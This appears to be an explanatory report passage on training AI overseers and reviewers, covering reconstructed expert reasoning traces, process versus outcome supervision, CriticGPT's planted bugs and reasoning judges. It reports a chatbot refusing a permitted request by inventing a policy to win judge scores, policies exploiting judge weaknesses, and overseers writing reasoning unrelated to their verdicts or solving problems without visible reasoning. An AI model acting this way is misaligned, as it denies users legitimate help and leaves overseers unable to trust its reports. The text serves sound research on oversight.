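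In the second case, the model used what the person did next to infer a complaint that never existed. Someone who reconstructs a reviewer's thinking from a rejection could easily make the same mistake.

The recorded thoughts also contained information that the models had not inferred. When the same three models predicted a person's next message, access to the thoughts raised their average score from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Chatbot users' thoughts may be harder to infer than those of code reviewers, who share technical standards and have fewer private motives. Jin and colleagues point out that writing thoughts down may have changed them, and that people can only report thoughts they are aware of.

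Model-written thinking can also be too tidy. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems. The study gave GPT-4.1 what a student had just said and had it write the student's next remark. The model's remarks had little in common with the real ones, scoring 0.16 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning. They were also much longer and followed more smoothly from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model laid out the problem from the start and solved it in several steps.

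Giving the model the full problem and the tutor's feedback raised the similarity only to 0.19 and made its remarks even smoother. It also made the model more overconfident about the students. They got about 36% of their steps right, but the model's predictions averaged 69% with little context and 83% with more.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it had only brief instructions to act like a beginner. Experts also reason more coherently than beginners, so the mismatch might be smaller for experienced reviewers. But even experienced reviewers open files that turn out not to matter and suspect problems that turn out not to exist. If the reconstructed traces leave these out, a learner gets no practice in recovering from a wrong idea, which was the problem with Hu and Clune's early agent.

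### Reconstructing the money-transfer review

The result for the money-transfer change depends on whether the archive includes the calling file. If it does, a capable model can notice that the new lines don't check the amount, find the check in the caller, and approve. The model can supply these missing steps even if the reviewer took different ones. The company can then test the trace against the code by confirming that the check exists and searching for other callers.

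If the file is missing, the same method does harm. A sensible reviewer who saw only the change would object, or say that it depends on the caller. The filter discards traces that end in either answer, because the actual reviewer approved. It keeps traces based on the assumption that the caller checks the amount, or on the claim that no check is needed. A model trained on them would learn to approve unsafe transfers and give a confident reason. More attempts make this worse, because at least one trace is then more likely to reach approval through bad reasoning.

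The filter treats an expert's mistakes the same way. If the reviewer missed a bug, only traces that also miss or excuse it can match the recorded verdict. A model could also write a thorough assessment to justify QinetiQ's support for the Nimrod safety case, though QinetiQ had not read the reports. When the recorded verdict is the median of several people's ratings, there may be no single line of reasoning to reconstruct.

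A model can learn to review well from steps the reviewer never went through, as long as the reasoning is sound. But invented steps mislead anyone who takes them as evidence of how the reviewer decided, so the company should label model-written traces and store them apart from human ones.

Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the expert several generated traces and asking which is closest to their own reasoning. This takes much less effort than writing a trace. But people readily accept reasons that someone else proposes, as the designers who used ClearFairy did, so the choices should include "none of these".

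The company could decide which reviews to ask about by counting how many of the 16 traces reach the reviewer's decision. Suppose the reviewer approved the change, but 15 traces end in an objection and only one ends in approval. The record may lack evidence, the reviewer may have made a mistake, or the model may have missed a step. Zhang and colleagues' method would train on the one trace that ends in approval, but the other 15 are a good reason to ask the reviewer what they knew.

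## Process supervision and training on outcomes alone

A company can train a model to review work without giving it any reasoning to copy. The model reviews in its own way and receives feedback, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, which for an overseer is the verdict, while process supervision gives feedback on each step.

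### What an expert can mark

In review work, process supervision can mean marking the steps of the work under review or marking the steps of the overseer's own reasoning. Suppose the money-transfer change has three parts. It reads the amount and the account numbers, subtracts the amount from one account, and adds it to the other. If no caller checks the amount, an expert who marks the work would put a cross against the subtraction. An expert who marks the overseer's reasoning would instead read something like this:

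1. The new lines don't check the amount.
2. A negative amount would take money from the wrong account.
3. The calling file rejects negative amounts.
4. Nothing else calls this function.
5. Approve.

If a payroll program also calls the function, the expert puts a cross against step 4.

| What the expert marks | What the marks record | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the change | Where the fault is | Why it is a fault, and what the expert looked at to find it |
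| Steps of the overseer's reasoning | Which of the overseer's claims are right | How the expert would have reviewed the change, and any check the overseer left out |

Marking each part of a code change as right or wrong gives a learner no new information if the change was approved, because every part would be marked right. Much of a code review archive consists of such changes, approved without comment.

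Marks on the overseer's reasoning are useful for approvals too, but an expert can only mark what the overseer wrote. If the overseer never considered other callers, its reasoning has no step 4 for the expert to mark wrong. The marks can also reward a guess. An overseer that couldn't open the calling file might still write step 3, and an expert who knows the file would mark it correct.

### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

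*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment with step labels, in which OpenAI researchers trained models to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found that process and outcome supervision led to similar results on easier school problems.

A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The published training set has 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 per solution. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best judge so far had rated highly, because each was certain to contain a mistake the judge had missed.

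The new judge learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and it multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, would score about 0.60. For each of 500 test problems, the judge picked the solution with the highest score from a large number of solutions, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. It did better than a judge trained only on whether final answers were right, and better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the new judge scored 72.9%, the judge trained on final answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

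This comparison is not quite fair, because the two judges had learned from different solutions. The outcome-trained judge had about ten times as many, but they had not been selected to be misleading. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large judge labeled the solutions instead of humans, and every small judge trained on the same solutions. Training on step labels still worked better than training on labels for whole solutions. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large judge than from a check of the final answer, since that check passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Choosing misleading solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

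Current models score far above 78% on such problems, and many of them learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Researchers have also produced step labels without people, by having a model finish a solution many times from each step and counting how often it reaches the correct answer.

Step labels remain useful for written proofs, which often have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and a verifier that looks for faults in them. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the faults the verifier reports are real. This check, a form of process supervision applied to the verifier's own claims, greatly reduced the number of invented faults.

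### Why mathematics suits step labels

A mathematical solution usually contains everything a marker needs. Each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, and competent markers mostly agree on which. One false step makes the solution unsound, so a marker can stop at the first one.

Safety arguments are harder to mark this way. The claim that every caller checks the amount can seem reasonable and still be false, so the marker has to look at the code. Many steps are also matters of degree, so two markers with the same evidence might give different marks to a claim that something is "very unlikely".

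Some of the worst faults in an argument are missing steps. For example, a safety argument for the EPR reactor could have assumed, without saying so, that its two computer systems wouldn't fail together. A reviewer marking each written step would then have no step to mark as wrong.

An assessor shouldn't stop at the first fault, because another part of the argument may make up for it. Multiplying the claims' probabilities is also risky. If an argument has eight claims, each 95% likely to be true, the product is 66%. That is too pessimistic if some claims are back-ups for others, and it can also mislead if one wrong assumption would make several claims fail together.

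Lightman and colleagues used test problems whose answers were easy to check, but they expected that problems in more complex fields would not have such answers. Experts in those fields would have to find each mistake without knowing in advance that there was one.

### When final verdicts are enough in theory

Recorded steps can greatly reduce the number of examples that an imitator needs. But a learner rewarded only for outcomes already sees the steps and lacks only scores for them. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied how much those scores help.

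Suppose an archive holds $n$ attempts of $H$ steps each, with one total reward per attempt. The learner looks for a way of scoring individual steps so that the scores in each attempt add up to its total. It can then use the scores as if an expert had supplied them. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\ln(|R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

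Here $\pi$ is any way of working the learner might adopt, $J(\pi)$ is its true average reward, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is the learner's estimate. $|R|$ is the number of scoring rules under consideration, $C$ measures coverage, and $\lesssim$ ignores a constant factor. For a fixed error, the number of attempts grows with the cube of $H$, so reviews with twice as many steps need up to eight times as many attempts. That may be a lot of attempts, but the growth is much slower than exponential growth, in which every added step multiplies the number needed.

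Coverage describes how well the archive represents what the learner may do later. For each combination of a situation and an action, we divide how often it would occur under the new way of working by how often it occurred in the archive. $C$ is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose a review has 20 yes-or-no choices, and each arises whatever the earlier answers were. If past reviewers answered at random and the new overseer always answers yes, it gives each of its answers twice as often as they did, so $C$ is 2. Only about one in a million past reviews would contain all 20 yeses. Jia and colleagues show that it is enough for the archive to cover the individual choices, whereas a simpler analysis would have needed it to cover whole sequences.

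However, this advantage can disappear when the steps are written reasoning, because the situation at each step then normally includes everything the model has written so far. Two attempts are in the same situation only if all their earlier steps match, and $C$ can also reach a million. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that a reasonable number of verdicts will be enough.

Jia and colleagues also examine step labels that a company can compute from outcomes. Suppose that, from a certain point in a review, the overseer would reach the right verdict 60% of the time, or 90% of the time if it opened the calling file next. The advantage of opening the file is 0.3. They prove that rewarding steps by their advantage leads to the best policy, but that rewarding them by the chance of success after the step may not. Under the second method, a step that lowers the chance of success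 from 95% to 90% would earn the same reward as opening the file. To compute an advantage, the company needs trusted verdicts and the ability to run the overseer many times from the same point.

### When final verdicts teach too little

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to learners that gather their own attempts. If the task has good coverage, the number of attempts needed again grows with the cube of the number of steps. But they also constructed a two-step task in which the number grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward rule. If the learner received a reward for each step, the number would grow only with the square of that complexity. A review with few steps may therefore still be hard to learn from verdicts alone.

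The final result of a long review also gradually loses its connection with the early steps, because later steps can repair a bad start or spoil a good one. Emadi (2026) analyses this problem for both factories and AI in *The Critical Horizon*. If a share $\eta$ of the signal survives each step, only $\eta^{k}$ is left after $k$ steps. At $\eta = 0.85$, about 4% is left after 20 steps.

In simplified form, the number of steps over which $n$ final results are still informative is

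$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)},$$

where $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the original signal. Emadi's example is a chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. At $\eta = 0.85$, the limit is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. At $\eta = 0.90$, it is 72, and a final test is enough. Ten times as many wafers would extend the limit of 47 by only 14 stages.

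Running the overseer many times on the same case has limited benefit because the attempts resemble each other. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand attempts are no more useful than ten independent ones. An inspection works better because it gives a new signal about the steps just before it. When that signal fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced inspections are best. An expert who can't mark all 100 steps of a long assessment might therefore mark every tenth one.

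Emadi's result concerns tasks where $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues. How far Emadi's result applies to review depends on $\eta$, which nobody seems to have measured for overseers. If one early mistake nearly always led to a wrong verdict, the signal would fade much more slowly.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, look at what training does to one step at a time. They compare how often the final answer is right when the model takes a step with how often it is right when the model doesn't:

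$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step taken})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step not taken})}.$$

Training on final answers makes the step more common if $\rho$ is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. Suppose an overseer gives the right verdict 90% of the time when it opens the calling file and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Then $\rho$ is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and the overseer will learn to open the file. The extra code might confuse a weaker model, so that it is right only 45% of the time after opening the file. Its $\rho$ would be $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$, and training would teach it to stop opening the file, even though a good reviewer would open it.

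If every correct step has a clear enough advantage, the number of training rounds the model needs to learn the whole sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, the model can settle on wrong steps or take exponentially long. The analysis simplifies the problem considerably by assuming that the model already has the skills it needs and only has to choose among them. But it fits Dai and colleagues' observation that their image model got worse at finding the evidence when they rewarded it only for correct answers.

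These results suggest that before relying on verdicts alone, a company should check that the untrained model already does somewhat better when it takes the right steps. If it doesn't, a small number of expert demonstrations or step labels could help it enough for rewards for verdicts to start working.

### The case for leaving out expert reasoning

If a model passes that check, there are good reasons to let it find its own method. Recorded expert reasoning is expensive and incomplete, and some of it is false. Human methods also reflect human limits. A reviewer opens one caller because there isn't time to open forty. A model can read all forty every time, but if it learns to copy the reviewer, it may skip the other 39.

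Some earlier results are consistent with this. Li and colleagues produced better judges by rewarding correct verdicts than by imitating people's critiques, though rewarding verdicts used five times as many comparisons. Nayakanti and colleagues got better results on contracts from training on verdicts than on reconstructed reasoning.

Models can also judge better when they reason first, even if nobody has shown them how a particular expert thinks. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models that can answer at once or write out their reasoning first. The models had to choose the better of two replies. These are the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

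| Method | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Answer at once, after seven past cases with verdicts | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | about 8 |
| Answer at once, with written criteria | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | about 1.3 |
| Reason first | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | about 1.8 |

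Having the model reason before deciding raised the average by about 10.5 percentage points. Giving it seven past cases raised the average by 4.5 points and took far more computation. Reasoning also made the model harder to mislead with long answers or claims about what most people prefer.

The exception was safety, where written criteria worked best, probably because the right answer depends on a policy that a model can't work out for itself. For example, the criteria defined a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. Red-team triage also depends on policy, so a triage model may need the company's rules even if it doesn't need the triagers' reasoning. The smallest model was right less than half the time on hard chat and safety even when it reasoned first, so reasoning can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task.

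### Planted and known bugs

Training on verdicts works best when the verdicts are correct. Past approvals are unreliable because approved code sometimes turns out to have bugs, so OpenAI deliberately created faults to train CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how.

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and adds a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it during a review, and checks that an existing AI critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
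3. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, including one made from their own description.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the critic learns to write critiques that score well.

In the money transfer example, a contractor might delete the caller's check and write, "The amount can now be negative." Training the critic doesn't require a record of how a reviewer would have found this fault, such as which file they would have opened first, but it does use the contractor's explanation of the fault. So CriticGPT is good evidence that an overseer can be trained without a record of how experts search for faults, but weaker evidence that it can be trained without their explanations.

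Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, both on planted bugs and on bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with. They estimate that a model without the critic training would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT on planted bugs.

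CriticGPT found more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found mistakes in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who could see the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques did so 6% of the time, though they looked at all kinds of answers, not only those CriticGPT had flagged.

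Planted bugs also have limits. In the CriticGPT study, they were more severe than natural bugs and harder for people to find, and the code was short and in a single file. CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. A company could plant faults that span several files, but not faults that nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's later reviewer can read a whole repository and run code, and Trębacz and colleagues report that dedicated training for code review improved it further. They judge a possible comment by its expected value:

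$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a review comment takes 5 minutes to read, a real bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. If the comment has an 80% chance of being right, it saves $48 - 5 - 4 = 39$ minutes on average. At a 10% chance it loses 17 minutes on average, so the reviewer should not post it. A label of "bug" or "no bug" doesn't include these times, so people have to supply them.

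The code reviewer has different settings for training and for everyday use. When it checks a coding model during training, it can raise more false alarms and may see extra information about the task. In everyday use, it has to be more selective or people will ignore it. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, though some of those comments may have been bad advice.

Tests on known bugs also can't judge a new finding, so a person has to check it. Automatic verdicts are in limited supply too. *Aletheia* (2026), which studies how to train models to verify code, points out that complete programs with tests are scarce even in collections of competitive programming problems.

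### When nobody has a trusted verdict

Many safety arguments contain no planted bug and can't be checked by running a test. A company could reward its overseer for agreeing with past assessors, but on the reactor and AI risk archives described earlier, an overseer that approved everything would receive the maximum reward.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, simulated this situation using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the expert. It scored chatbot replies from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to copy the large model's reasoning and were then rewarded for accurate scores. The researchers then used each judge to train a chatbot and used the large model to rate the trained chatbots.

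After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the large model about equally well on a fixed set of replies, but they had very different effects on the chatbots trained with them. When a chatbot was trained with a non-reasoning judge, its scores from that judge kept rising while its scores from the large model began to fall, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Chatbots trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and the large model.

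Liu and colleagues also trained judges to reason by rewarding them only for accurate scores. This wasn't enough, and they concluded that access to the large model's reasoning was essential. Giving the other judges a list of criteria written by the large model didn't solve the problem either. These results are the best evidence here against relying on verdicts alone, because the weakness showed up only when another model was being optimized for the judge's scores. A company that tested its overseer on archived cases could easily miss it.

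The large model's reasoning was complete and came from the same process as its scores. Human rationales are often incomplete and come from a different process than the scores, so they may help less.

The successful chatbots had also learned to exploit the scoring. One of them, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, would refuse a request for breaking a usage policy, invent a policy that fitted the request, and then declare the refusal appropriate. The large model gave these replies high scores, as did GPT-4.1, which preferred the chatbot to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a creative writing test. The reasoning judges had learned the expert's method well enough to make the same mistake. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the replies.

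A developer could do the same thing to an AI assessor without meaning to. Revising a safety case until the assessor approves it might produce an argument that passes because of the assessor's weaknesses.

Rewarding a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts helps only partly. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons less like those of human experts. When training rewarded both, agreement with the experts' reasons rose from 25% to 37%. The judge still missed most of the experts' points, and matching them is useful only if the experts were right.

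An overseer's individual claims are easier for an expert to check. Many more people could check a claim that two supposedly independent computers share a power supply than could say with confidence whether a reactor's accident rate is really once in 10,000 years. The meta-verification in *DeepSeekMath-V2* works this way, and it would stop an overseer from earning rewards for invented faults, but it would not reveal faults the overseer failed to mention. To address those, a company could train the overseer on safety cases with planted defeaters, as OpenAI did with bugs.

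### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes marks on an overseer's reasoning less reliable. An overseer could decide immediately to approve the money-transfer change, then write five sound steps because experts tend to tick such steps. Marks on the work under review aren't affected, since the code or safety case is still there to read.

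The problem will probably grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training makes models better at reasoning without writing out the steps, and that reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

A company can still test whether the written steps affect the verdict by deleting the caller's check and repeating the review, as in the earlier test of written rationales. If the overseer approves both versions and cites the check each time, even after it was deleted, then the expert who marked step 3 as correct in the first review rewarded a sentence that had no influence on the verdict.
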